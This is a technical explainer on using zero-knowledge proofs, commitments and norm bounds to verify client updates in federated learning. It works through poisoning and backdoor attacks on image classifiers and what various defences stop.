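# Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Client Updates in Federated Learning

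## Federated rounds, hidden updates and zero-knowledge proofs

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays where it is held, whether on millions of phones or at a handful of hospitals or banks. Each participant, called a client, trains the current model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update. A central server, often called the aggregator, combines the updates into a new model and sends it out for the next round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) gave the method its name and its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. One use they had in mind was next-word prediction on phone keyboards.

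Updates can reveal the data they were computed from, so designers often use cryptography to hide them from the server. The server then cannot tell an honest update from one made to damage the model. A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince the server that its hidden update obeys some rule, such as a limit on its size, without revealing anything else about it.

### One round of federated averaging

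Write $w_t$ for the model at the start of round $t$: a vector with one entry per parameter. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, splits them into batches and for each batch $b$ takes the step

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures the model's error on the batch, the gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction in which that error grows fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After one or more passes over its data the client arrives at its own model $w_{t+1}^k$. Its update is the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data weigh more:

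$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k.$$

The two forms agree because the weights add up to one. If every client takes a single step on all of its data, $\Delta_k$ is client $k$'s gradient times $-\eta$, and the algorithm is called FedSGD.

Suppose a model has two parameters, currently $(0.5, -0.2)$, and three clients hold 100 examples each. Client A's update is $(0.3, -0.1)$, B's is $(0.1, 0.2)$ and C's is $(-0.1, 0.2)$. Their average is $(0.1, 0.1)$, so the new model is $(0.6, -0.1)$. If C held 200 examples, its weight would rise to one half and the average would be $(0.05, 0.125)$. In either case the server needs only the total of the weighted updates and the total number of examples, not any client's individual update.

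### What an update gives away

A keyboard's language model commonly has, for each word in its vocabulary, at least one parameter whose gradient is non-zero only when the user has typed that word. Anyone who looks at the non-zero entries of an update can therefore read off the words a user recently typed, as Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*.

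Recovering an image takes slightly more work. Suppose the first layer of the network is fully connected, and each neuron multiplies the whole input $x$ by its weights, adds a number called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. For one example that activates the neuron, the gradient for the weights is $c\,x$ and the gradient for the bias is $c$, for some number $c$, so dividing the first by the second gives exactly $x$. For instance, if a client sends $(0.6, 1.0)$ for the weights and $0.2$ for the bias, its input was $(3, 5)$.

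When a batch holds many examples, several of them usually activate the same neuron, and the quotient is a useless mixture. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, get around this by finding a neuron that only one example activated, recovering that example, and subtracting its share from all the other gradients. This leaves other neurons with a single example, and the process repeats. They only observed an honestly trained network, and recovered 94–100% of batches of up to 128 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The attack needs that fully connected first layer and a client that sends the gradient of a single batch.

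An older family of attacks searches for the data instead of calculating it. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, started from a random guess at the input, computed the gradient it would produce, and adjusted the guess until the two gradients matched. They recovered images accurate to the pixel. How well this works in real deployments is disputed. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested such searches on modern image classifiers and object detectors and judged reconstruction improbable in the configurations people deploy, even from a single image. Their conclusion does not cover the division trick above or attacks that use a model of what the client's data probably looks like. They also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly predicted readmission after heart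 failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might expose patient data, and the project went no further.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. In its most common form, each client adds a random mask to its update, and the masks cancel in the sum. A mask hides a number perfectly only if all possible values of the mask are equally likely, which requires a finite set of values. Updates are vectors of real numbers, so the client must first convert their entries to values from a finite set.

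The usual conversion is fixed-point encoding. The client multiplies each entry by an agreed scale, rounds to a whole number, and keeps the remainder after division by an agreed prime $p$. With a scale of 10 and $p = 101$, the entry $0.3$ becomes $3$ and $-0.1$ becomes $-1$, which is $100$ modulo $101$. To decode, the server reads 0 to 50 as non-negative numbers and 51 to 100 as negative ones. Real systems use a much larger prime and a much finer scale. *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), for instance, kept six decimal places. Masking works with any modulus, but the commitments and proofs below need a prime.

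Adding encoded numbers keeps their scale, but multiplying two of them squares it. The squared length of A's update is $3^2 + 100^2$, which is $10$ modulo $101$. Dividing by the squared scale, $10 \times 10$, gives the correct value of $0.10$. The modulus must also be larger than any result an honest client can produce. Otherwise a large number can come out as a small one, and a dishonest client can exploit this wrap-around.

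For the masks, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector that the server does not know. One of the two adds it and the other subtracts it. Let A and B share $(17, 64)$, A and C share $(88, 5)$, and B and C share $(40, 73)$:

| Client | Update | Encoded | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, −0.1) | (3, 100) | + (17, 64) + (88, 5) | (7, 68) |
| B | (0.1, 0.2) | (1, 2) | − (17, 64) + (40, 73) | (24, 11) |
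| C | (−0.1, 0.2) | (100, 2) | − (88, 5) − (40, 73) | (73, 25) |
| Sum modulo 101 | (0.3, 0.3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |

The server adds the last column, gets $(3, 3)$, decodes it to $(0.3, 0.3)$ and divides by three. It learns nothing about A's update from $(7, 68)$, because every update A could have had would produce that vector under some mask.

In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients saves traffic by agreeing on a short seed, which both expand into the same long mask. Clients also share pieces of their secrets with one another, so that if one drops out mid-round, the remaining clients can help the server remove its masks. With 1,024 clients and updates of about a million 16-bit entries, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

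Masking cannot hide what the sum itself reveals. In the keyboard case, the server still learns that somebody typed a given word. If B and C give the server their own updates, it can subtract them from the sum to find A's. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation alone also fails against some attacks that test whether a particular record was in the training data, so designers usually combine it with differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise.

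### What hidden updates let through

All of this assumes that the clients are honest. Bonawitz and colleagues considered servers that try to learn clients' private data or lie about which clients have dropped out, but in every case they assumed that the clients follow the protocol.

Suppose client C submits $(-4.0, 3.0)$ in place of $(-0.1, 0.2)$. This encodes to $(61, 30)$ and, with the same masks as before, goes out as $(34, 53)$, which looks exactly as random to the server as $(73, 25)$ did. The sum now decodes to $(-3.6, 3.1)$, and the model moves from $(0.5, -0.2)$ to about $(-0.7, 0.83)$. If the server had seen the plain updates, it could have spotted C easily, because C's vector has length 5, against roughly 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. With masks in place, it can at best notice that the total is odd, but it can't tell which client is responsible, and among thousands of clients it may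 not notice even that. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that once secure aggregation conceals the local models, an attacker can submit any parameters.

Averaging is weak protection because client C knows roughly how many clients take part. C can shift the average by a vector $d$ by adding $3d$ to its update in a round of three equally weighted clients, or $1000d$ in a round of a thousand. A client that can also estimate the sum of the other clients' updates well can make the new model roughly what it wants.

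In model poisoning, a client submits an update built to do damage instead of one produced by the prescribed training. In data poisoning, the client runs the prescribed training correctly, but on corrupted or chosen data. The textbook example is label flipping, where the attacker changes only the labels of the training inputs. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) reports that model poisoning has been more successful than data poisoning among attacks meant only to make the model worse for everyone.

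A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as images with a small patch in one corner. The model works normally on all other inputs. The term describes the attacker's aim, and the attacker can plant a backdoor through the data, the update or both. In free-riding, the mildest offence, a client does no training and submits a plausible update to receive the finished model or a reward. Free-riding is also easy, because anyone can sample a vector that satisfies a size limit without training, as Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) observe in the survey *SoK*.

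### Commitments

Before a client can prove anything about a hidden number, it must fix that number, or it could change its story later. A commitment does this. It is a short value that reveals nothing about the number inside and that the client can later open in only one way. The scheme that matters most here goes back to Pedersen, in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, from 1991. It uses a group of prime order $p$, a set of $p$ elements that one can multiply together and in which exponents behave like numbers modulo $p$, and two public elements $g$ and $h$. To commit to $w$, the client draws a random number $s$ and publishes

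$$K = g^{w} h^{s}.$$

For any other value $w'$ there is exactly one $s'$ that would have given the same $K$, so $K$ on its own reveals nothing about $w$. The client still cannot claim later to have committed to $w'$, because finding $s'$ would require finding the exponent $x$ for which $h = g^x$, and nobody knows how to do that in a feasible time in a well-chosen large group. Whoever sets up the scheme must pick $g$ and $h$ so that nobody learns $x$.

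Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside. For the first coordinates of the three honest updates, with random numbers 20, 45 and 70,

$$g^{3}h^{20} \cdot g^{1}h^{45} \cdot g^{100}h^{70} = g^{104}h^{135} = g^{3}h^{34},$$

since exponents wrap around at 101. The product commits to 3, the correct sum. Anyone can compute it from the three public commitments without opening any of them, and the server can then compare it with the total it obtained from the masked updates. For a long vector, a client can use a separate base for each coordinate, $g_1^{w_1} g_2^{w_2} \cdots h^s$, and commit to a million entries with one group element.

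A commitment does not restrict the number inside. C can commit to $-40$ as easily as to $-1$.

### Proofs about hidden numbers

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover, here usually the client, convince a verifier, here usually the server, that a statement is true. It has three properties. Completeness means an honest prover with a true statement always convinces the verifier. Soundness means a prover with a false statement has only a negligible probability of convincing the verifier. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

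These can look incompatible until one sees a small case. Suppose client A wants to show that it knows the number inside $K = g^w h^s$:

1. A draws two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and sends $T = g^a h^b$.
2. The server replies with a random challenge $e$.
3. A answers with $z_1 = a + e w$ and $z_2 = b + e s$.
4. The server accepts if $g^{z_1} h^{z_2} = T \cdot K^{e}$.

If $w = 3$, $s = 20$, $a = 50$, $b = 7$ and $e = 10$, then $z_1 = 80$ and $z_2 = 207$, which is $5$ modulo $101$, and both sides of the check equal $g^{80} h^{5}$.

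An honest client passes whatever the challenge, because the exponents match. If a client could answer two different challenges for the same $T$, anyone with both answers could subtract them and solve for $w$ and $s$. A client that does not know $w$ and $s$ can therefore prepare for at most one challenge, so it passes one time in 101. In a group of realistic size, the chance is too small to matter. The conversation also keeps A's secret hidden, because anybody could produce one that looks right without knowing it, by choosing $e$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ first and working out the $T$ that fits.

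A phone acting as the prover may go offline while it waits for a challenge. The Fiat–Shamir transformation avoids this wait by having the client compute the challenge $e$ itself, as a hash of $T$, $K$ and the statement. The hash is a number that nobody can predict without computing it, so the client must still settle on $T$ before it knows $e$. However, the client can now try many values of $T$ in private, so the range of possible challenges must be very large. Including the client's identity and the round number in the hash prevents anyone from passing off a copied proof as their own or reusing it in a later round.

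Soundness usually holds only against provers with limited computing power. In a 2022 book on such protocols, Thaler distinguishes proofs in the strict sense from arguments, where false "proofs" may exist but finding one would take an impractical amount of computing power. Most federated learning systems use arguments, though papers on these systems still call these arguments proofs.

### Range proofs and SNARKs

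A range proof shows that a committed number lies in a stated interval, and it can work directly on the commitment. Suppose every encoded coordinate must lie between $-4$ and $3$. A's second coordinate is $-1$. Multiplying its commitment by $g^4$ shifts the number to $3$, and A must now show that this number is between 0 and 7, which means it fits in three binary digits. A commits to the digits 1, 1 and 0 separately and proves that each is either 0 or 1 with a small variant of the exchange above. The server then checks that the digit commitments, weighted by 1, 2 and 4, recombine to the shifted commitment. C's $-40$ shifts to $-36$, which is $65$ modulo $101$. C cannot produce a valid proof because 65 does not fit in three binary digits.

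A SNARK works for any computation that can be written as a circuit of additions and multiplications modulo a prime. *zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual three algorithms. Key generation takes the circuit and produces a proving key and a verification key. Proving takes the proving key, the public statement and the prover's secret inputs, and produces a proof. Verification needs only the verification key, the statement and the proof. The proof stays the same size however large the circuit is, and the time to check it grows only with the length of the public statement. Some SNARKs need a trusted setup, in which anyone who kept the secret random numbers used to generate the keys could forge proofs. According to Rizzini and colleagues, systems without a trusted setup produce larger proofs.

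The prover does most of the computation. Neural-network training in fixed-point arithmetic involves many comparisons and rounding steps, which are easy for an ordinary processor but awkward in a circuit that can only add and multiply. The usual remedy is to break numbers into binary digits, as a range proof does. Rizzini and colleagues estimate that the work of checking a limit on an update grows with the number of model parameters, while the work of proving the training itself grows with that number times the number of examples times the number of passes over them. For a client with 1,000 examples and five passes, the additional factor is 5,000.

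## Deciding what must be proved, and to whom

A proof of training can cost thousands of times as much as a check on an update's size, so designers have to decide early which statements are worth proving and who will check them. Rizzini and colleagues sort what a federated system might prove into seven claims, four about a client and three about the server:

| Claim | About | What a proof of it establishes |
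|---|---|---|
| Data binding | Client | The update belongs to a dataset that the client committed to in advance |
| Correct training | Client | The prescribed training, run on that dataset from the current model, produces the update |
| Admissible update | Client | The update obeys a stated rule, such as a limit on its length (a norm bound) |
| Freshness | Client | The client made the proof for this round |
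| Correct admission set | Server | The server accepted exactly the updates that pass the agreed checks |
| Correct aggregation | Server | The new model combines exactly the accepted updates, by the stated rule |
| One result for everyone | Server | All parties received the same model |

Data binding is usually a single step at the start. The client publishes a commitment to its dataset, and all its later proofs refer to that commitment.

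### Which claims imply which

An update can be admissible without coming from training. If the only rule is that an update's length may not exceed 0.5, client C can submit $(0.3, 0.4)$ without looking at its data. Correct training guarantees an admissible update only if the prescribed procedure enforces the limit, for example by scaling down every update longer than 0.5. Otherwise, an honest client with unusual data can follow the procedure exactly and still exceed the limit.

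A proof of correct training gives little protection without data binding, because a client can invent data that produce the update it wants. Suppose the model predicts $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$, and its loss on an example with correct answer $y$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2$. One training step changes $w$ by $\eta\,(y - w \cdot x)\,x$. The current $w$ is $(0.5, -0.2)$, the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, and C wants to submit the damaging update $(-4.0, 3.0)$. It makes up a single example, $x = (-4, 3)$ with $y = 7.4$. Since $w \cdot x = -2.6$, $y - w \cdot x$ is 10, and the step is exactly $(-4.0, 3.0)$. C can now give a valid proof that the prescribed training produced this update. If C had been required to commit to its data before seeing the current model, it could not have tailored the example to it, though it could still have committed to bad data.

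Client proofs also don't constrain the server. Suppose A, B and C send valid proofs for their honest updates, and the server leaves A out and counts C twice. The average is then about $(-0.03, 0.2)$ instead of $(0.1, 0.1)$, although every update in it has a valid proof. Leaving A out violates correct admission, and counting C twice violates correct aggregation. Admission and aggregation become a single claim only if the aggregation proof re-checks every client's proof inside it.

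A proof from the server alone leaves an equally serious gap, because the server can prove that it added the updates correctly even when one of them was C's $(-4.0, 3.0)$. zkFL has the server prove its aggregation but, according to Rizzini and colleagues, assumes that clients are honest.

### Threats and the claims that answer them

| Threat | Claims that address it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
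| Scaled-up update | Admissible update, if the rule limits size | Harmful updates within the limit |
| Free-riding | Correct training with data binding | Training on worthless data |
| Replay of an old proof | Freshness | A new proof about an old update |
| Server leaves out a client | Correct admission set, one result for everyone | Updates that never enter the record |
| Tampered global model | Correct aggregation | Bad updates that the server combines correctly |
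| Different models for different clients | One result for everyone | Clients that do not consult the shared record |
| Fake identities | None | The whole threat |
| Poisoned data | None | The whole threat, even when the training is correct |

Rizzini and colleagues list admissible updates among the defences against free-riding, but a client can keep its update within a size limit without doing any training. They also accept weaker evidence than a full proof of training, such as a proof that the client's model reaches a certain accuracy, because, they argue, the client must have done some meaningful work to reach it.

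A server that leaves out clients is hard to catch from its own records. If a client's update is missing, an auditor cannot tell whether the server ignored it or the client's battery died. In the scheme Rizzini and colleagues describe, each client therefore writes its submission to an append-only log as well as sending it to the server. Anyone can then compare the log with the submissions the server accepted.

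An attacker with fake identities can defeat even a complete set of proofs. In a round of three equally weighted clients with a length limit of 0.5, C can contribute at most $0.5/3$, or about 0.17, to the average. If C registers as eight clients alongside A and B, it can contribute $8 \times 0.5/10 = 0.4$, and all eight proofs are valid and fresh. The server can also prove that it admitted the right set, since each of the eight passed the agreed checks. Rizzini and colleagues found no system that fully solves the problem. The remedies they name, such as requiring a stake, setting quotas or verifying the identity behind each device, all depend on something outside the proofs. A few hospitals that know one another can check who is joining far more easily than the operator of an app that anyone can install.

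Proofs of data binding and correct training do not keep out poisoned data, because a client can commit to mislabelled examples before the first round and train on them exactly as prescribed.

### Who checks

The server must check clients' claims during the round because it decides whether to include each update. It cannot verify its own conduct on others' behalf, so other clients, an auditor or the public must check the claims about the server. If these verifiers do not trust the server to have checked the clients properly, they must also be able to repeat those checks.

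Who must be convinced affects the kind of proof a designer can use. If the server picks the challenge, a record of the exchange is no evidence to an auditor who wasn't present, because anyone can forge such a record. If the challenge comes from a hash instead, the proof is non-interactive, and the auditor can repeat the check later.

Some methods of verifying aggregation do not let outsiders check the result. In VerifyNet, a 2020 scheme, verification requires secret values that a trusted authority gives participants during setup, so a regulator without those values cannot verify anything. This is one of the reasons Rizzini and colleagues leave VerifyNet out of their comparison.

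A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that signs a report of the code it runs. Anyone who checks the report must trust the manufacturer's keys and separately review the code to know that it does the right thing.

Auditors matter most where the law requires organisations to show that they comply. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) gives the example of hospitals that train a diagnostic model together. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires them to demonstrate compliance with its principles, and the EU AI Act sets requirements on training data and record-keeping for high-risk medical systems. With non-interactive proofs, a supervisory authority or a body that certifies medical devices can check the recorded messages of a round without seeing any patient data.

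Making the evidence fully public can reduce clients' privacy. In *FedPoP*, İşler, van Kempen and colleagues (2025) point out that systems built on public ledgers can expose which clients took part and how often. Their own system lets a client prove to a company that holds the finished model that it helped train it, without revealing which client it is. Proof of participation is not among the seven claims, and their design assumes that clients do not poison their updates.

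### What the public statement must contain

A verifier sees a proof and its public inputs, the values the proof is about. In PoCoFL, a client's public inputs are its identity, the round number, the rule it claims to obey, the current model, its commitments, any other public values the rule requires, and the system's parameters. The server compares these inputs with the values it expects before it checks the proof, and it rejects a second message from the same client in the same round.

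If the hash that produces the challenge omits the round number, the server can reuse an old proof. Suppose the server wants A's update from round 1 to count again in round 2, when A's phone is off. In round 1, A committed to its first coordinate with $K = g^3 h^{20}$ and proved that it knew the committed number. The proof consisted of $T = g^{50} h^7$ and the answers $z_1 = 80$ and $z_2 = 5$ to the challenge $e = 10$, which A computed by hashing its identity, $K$ and $T$. In round 2, the server enters the same commitment and proof in the record under A's name. An auditor computes the hash, gets 10 again, and finds that both sides of the check equal $g^{80} h^5$, so the auditor accepts a contribution that A never made to round 2.

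Now suppose that the hash also covers the round number, and that A's challenge in round 1 was again 10. For round 2 the auditor computes a different challenge, say 62. The left side of the check is still $g^{80} h^5$, but the right side has become

$$T \cdot K^{62} = g^{50 + 186}\, h^{7 + 1240} = g^{236}\, h^{1247} = g^{34} h^{35},$$

since exponents wrap around at 101. The check fails, and the server cannot make a new proof because it does not know the numbers inside $K$. A non-interactive proof of a size limit needs the same protection.

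The round number does not stop A itself from committing to its old update again and generating a new proof that it is short enough. Preventing this would require a proof that A computed the update by training correctly from the current model, with that model included as a public input.

If the public inputs do not include a commitment to the update that the server will add, C can prove that one vector is short and submit another. Each client must also prove how many training examples it used, because that number sets its weight in the average. If A and B hold 100 examples each and C claims 10,000, C's update gets 98% of the weight.

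### What existing systems prove

Rizzini and colleagues compare 13 systems, seven based on zero-knowledge proofs and six on trusted hardware. They count ten that support correct aggregation, six that support correct training (two of which use zero-knowledge proofs), and five that support admissible updates. Three ensure that everyone gets the same result, two support data binding, two support a correct admission set, and one supports freshness.

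These counts are probably too low for some claims. For each claim, the count equals the number of systems for which the survey tabulates an overhead, so it seems to leave out systems that support the claim but have no reported overhead. Elsewhere, the survey describes three systems as verifying data, and it describes defences against replay in two systems besides the one it counts.

Even so, difficulty does not explain which claims systems include. Few systems prove freshness or that everyone receives the same result, although Rizzini and colleagues rate these claims as the easiest to implement. They conclude that no system is comprehensive yet. VerifiableFL comes closest, with reported overhead for all seven claims, but it depends on a kind of protected environment that ordinary hardware does not yet provide.

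### Choosing the rule: PoCoFL

An admissible update can mean much more than a short one. George and colleagues let the participants agree on a rule, which they call a policy, and have each client prove that it complied. They built four examples:

- In ordinary federated learning, the client proves that the current model plus its update has a loss below an agreed threshold on its committed dataset. It also proves the size of that dataset, which fixes its weight.
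- In continual learning, where the model takes on new tasks one after another, the client proves that its model has stayed close to its own last accepted model. Changes count for more in parameters that mattered for earlier tasks.
- In personalised learning, where each client also keeps a private model, the client proves that this model nearly minimises an agreed objective and that the shared update follows from it by a set formula.
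- Where clients encrypt their updates so that no single server can read them, the client proves a limit on every entry and on the total length.

The loss and continual-learning policies do not prove that the client ran the prescribed training. If the current model already fits a client's data well enough, the client can satisfy the loss policy with an update of zero. The server must also prove that it combined the recorded updates correctly, but it can still leave an update out of the record. George and colleagues do not address collusion between clients and the server. On a cloud machine with 32 virtual processors, a client's proof took from 2.5 seconds for the encrypted size limit to more than ten minutes for the personalised policy.

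The loss policy was tested as a defense for a classifier of handwritten digits, trained with 100 clients for 100 rounds. In two of the rounds, 20% of the clients submitted a model that always answers 0. Final accuracy was 49.4% when the server rejected updates that broke the policy and 33.1% when it accepted every update. With the continual-learning policy, final accuracy on the first of four tasks was 32.9%, compared with 18.8% without it, but accuracy on the newest task was 21.4%, compared with 28.5% without it.

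George and colleagues applied the policies in these runs without generating any proofs, and they picked the thresholds by repeated experiment. The attackers also did not try to satisfy the policy. An attacker could commit to a dataset containing only images of the digit 0. A model that always answers 0 would have a very low loss on that dataset, and the attacker's proof would be valid.

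## Choosing a norm bound and testing what it stops

Which attacks a norm bound stops depends mostly on how the limit $B$ compares with the length of honest clients' updates and on how often an attacker takes part.

### The arithmetic of scaled updates

In a round of 100 equally weighted clients, an attacker must submit a vector of length 100 to shift the average by 1. If no update may be longer than 2, one attacker can shift the average by at most $2/100 = 0.02$ in a round. Ten attackers who all push in the same direction can shift it by 0.2. In general, $m$ attackers among $n$ clients can shift it by at most

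$$\frac{mB}{n}.$$

This limit applies to each round separately, so an attacker who pushes in the same direction for 50 rounds can produce a total shift of $50 \times 0.02 = 1$, which the bound was supposed to prevent.

Whether the small shifts really add up depends on the honest clients, whose training pulls the model back towards parameters that fit their own data. As a rough model, suppose they undo a fraction $\rho$ of the accumulated shift $s_t$ in every round. Then

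$$s_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,s_t + \frac{mB}{n},$$

and the shift levels off at $mB/(n\rho)$. If honest clients undo a tenth of it each round, one attacker never gets beyond $0.02/0.1 = 0.2$. If they undo only a thousandth, the attacker can approach 20. Real training is messier than this, but the formula helps to explain why the same bound can work well against one backdoor and badly against another.

A server that sees the updates can enforce a bound by clipping. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), the server multiplies any update longer than the threshold $\tau$ by $\tau$ divided by its length, and leaves the others alone. Under a bound of 2, an update of length 4 shrinks to half its size and keeps its direction. A server that receives only masked updates can't clip them, so honest clients must clip their own updates before proving anything, and the server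 drops any update without a valid proof. Because every client needs to know the bound, the attacker knows it too.

### Limiting the length or the largest coordinate

The length in this calculation is the L2 norm, $\|u\|_2 = \sqrt{u_1^2 + \dots + u_d^2}$. An L∞ bound limits the largest coordinate instead, $\|u\|_\infty = \max_i |u_i|$. Client A's update $(0.3, -0.1)$ has an L2 norm of about 0.32 and an L∞ norm of 0.3.

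Under an L2 bound, an attacker can concentrate the entire permitted norm in a single parameter. An L∞ bound of $b$ prevents this, but it lets the attacker change all $d$ parameters by $b$ at once, giving an update with L2 norm $b\sqrt{d}$, which is large for large models. With 273,000 parameters and $b = 0.05$, this norm is about 26.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of bound against attacks on image classifiers before building a system that proves such bounds under secure aggregation. L∞ bounds of 0.01 for a network of 44,426 parameters and 0.05 for the one with 273,000 stopped a backdoor on common inputs without hurting accuracy, although the paper tested only one attack method against L∞ bounds. The attacker evidently could not make good use of the long vectors that these bounds still allow.

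The two norms also affect honest clients differently. In the smaller network, 0.87% of the coordinates of an honest update lay outside the range from $-0.01$ to $0.01$, compared with 81.8% for a scaled-up malicious one. To meet a per-coordinate bound of $0.01$, the honest client would have to cut back nearly 400 coordinates, which are the ones its training changed most. An L2 bound allows a few large coordinates if the rest are small, which is why it is common in research on robust training. Proving that an update meets an L2 bound takes more work, because the client must also prove statements about the squares of its coordinates.

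### Setting the threshold

A fixed number is the easiest threshold to explain and audit, but someone has to find it by experiment. Lycklama and colleagues found that L2 bounds of 1.0 for handwritten digits and 5.0 for small photographs worked. Looser bounds, 10 for digits and 30 for photographs, let attackers plant their backdoors. Tighter bounds, 0.1 for digits and 1.0 for photographs, slowed learning because honest clients had to clip away most of each update. The right value varies with the network, the training settings and the clients' data, so these bounds don't transfer to other systems.

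Honest updates also tend to get shorter as the model improves, so a fixed bound leaves an attacker more and more room. Lycklama and colleagues prefer to set the bound to the median length of the clients' updates multiplied by a small factor $r$. With $r = 1.5$, the bound ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for the digits, so the median length must have ranged from 0.16 to about 0.57. A fixed bound of 1.0 would have been less than twice the highest median and more than six times the lowest.

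*SABRE-FL* (2025) describes a version of norm bounding that uses the median update norm as the threshold. A server that clips would shorten about half of the updates, but a server that can only accept or reject them would reject about half unless clients clip in advance.

The server needs the lengths before it can set such a bound, so clients must either report them at the start of the round or accept a bound based on the previous round. Lycklama and colleagues consider the privacy lost by reporting lengths marginal. They also think clients needn't prove the reported lengths, since a median withstands false reports as long as fewer than half are false. False reports can still shift the median somewhat. If ten of 100 clients report enormous lengths, it moves to about the 56th percentile of the honest lengths, which is tolerable unless a few honest clients have far longer updates than the others.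 If the server has public data that resemble the clients' data, it can instead train on them and base the bound on the length of its own update.

A designer can also set a separate bound for each layer of the network. Suppose honest updates typically have length 1.2 in one layer and 0.5 in another, or about 1.3 overall. Under a single bound of 1.3, an attacker can put the entire change into the second layer, making it 2.6 times as large there as an honest client's. This worry is realistic, since *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier attack that finds the layers most important to a backdoor and concentrates its changes there. Separate bounds prevent this, but more honest clients will exceed one of them. If 5% of honest updates exceed the bound in any given layer, and the layers behave independently, then about 40% exceed at least one bound in a ten-layer network. The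 experiments below all apply one bound to the whole update.

However the bound is chosen, its drawbacks fall mainly on honest clients with unusual data. If a hospital's patients differ from everyone else's, the current model fits them poorly, so training changes it more, and the hospital's update might have length 4 where others have length 1. Under a bound of 2, the hospital must halve its update, which halves its influence on the model. If it doesn't clip the update, it has no influence at all. Lycklama and colleagues judge a bound by the global model's accuracy on ordinary test data. That accuracy could stay high even if the model got worse for the hospital's patients.

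### Backdoors on common inputs

The attack analysis in *RoFL* dates from 2021 to 2023, and its newest attack from 2022, but it is still unusually detailed about when a norm bound fails. *RoFL* tested attacks on two tasks. The first was to recognise handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, each treated as a client, with 30 clients per round. The second used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, divided among 100 clients with 40 per round. Training started from models that were already 88% and 80% accurate, respectively.

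In the first set of attacks, the attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones, or to label green cars as birds. It trained on a mixture of correct and mislabelled examples and then scaled up the resulting update. With no norm bound, one malicious client succeeded in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits and by 100 for the photographs, just enough to cancel the division in the average.

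L2 bounds of 4.0 and 5.0 stopped this attack, even when the attacker adapted to them. Lycklama and colleagues tried three adaptive methods. The first keeps the update within the bound during malicious training, then scales it up to the bound. Neurotoxin changes only parameters that honest clients rarely change. Anticipate simulates the next few rounds and designs the update to survive them.

An attacker who controls one client in every round is stronger. Without a sufficiently tight bound, the backdoor worked on more than 95% of the targeted digits and more than 80% of the targeted photographs. Bounds of 1.0 and 5.0 prevented the backdoor, with hardly any loss of accuracy on the main task.

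The protection weakened as the attacker controlled more clients, as expected from the formula $mB/n$. With the median-based bound, the backdoor on digits almost never worked when attackers made up at most 6.6% of each round, but it worked more than half the time at 26.7%. On photographs, the attack did poorly when attackers made up at most 5% of the round and worked more than half the time at 50%.

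Lycklama and colleagues also tested attackers who only trained on mislabelled data. Under the bound, these attackers achieved at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of attackers who crafted their updates freely. A well-chosen bound therefore removes much of model poisoning's advantage over data poisoning, but does not make data poisoning less effective.

Attacks meant only to make the model worse are easier to stop. In the same experiments, they began to work only when the bound reached about 30 times the median length, while backdoors on common inputs worked at 15 times. Shejwalkar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for systems with thousands to billions of clients. When 1% of clients were malicious and the aggregation rule was designed to resist attacks, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm bounding protected the model as well as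 far more elaborate rules did. With plain averaging, malicious updates from 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy on a handwriting task from 83.4% to 73.4%.

They also found that limiting how much data each client may contribute is highly effective against poisoned data. An attacker gains from adding many mislabelled examples because they raise the loss and increase the update's norm.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

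The results change when the attacker targets inputs that honest clients seldom hold. Lycklama and colleagues tried to make the model read European-style sevens, which have a bar through the middle, as ones. For the photographs, they tried to make it label aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours as trucks.

A norm bound still stopped an attacker who took part in only one round, but not one who took part in every round. Under the median-based bound, the persistent attacker's backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds for the digits and after 500 rounds for the photographs. The same bound kept backdoors on common inputs below 10% success throughout. Attackers who followed the training procedure on mislabelled data also succeeded, so scaling up their updates hardly mattered.

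The difference arises because many honest writers hold ordinary sevens, and each of their updates pushes the model back towards reading them correctly. Almost nobody holds the barred sevens, so in the rough model above $\rho$ is close to zero and small shifts accumulate. The same difference appeared in a test without a bound. After a single malicious round, the backdoor on ordinary sevens disappeared within a few rounds, while the one on barred sevens lasted for at least 200.

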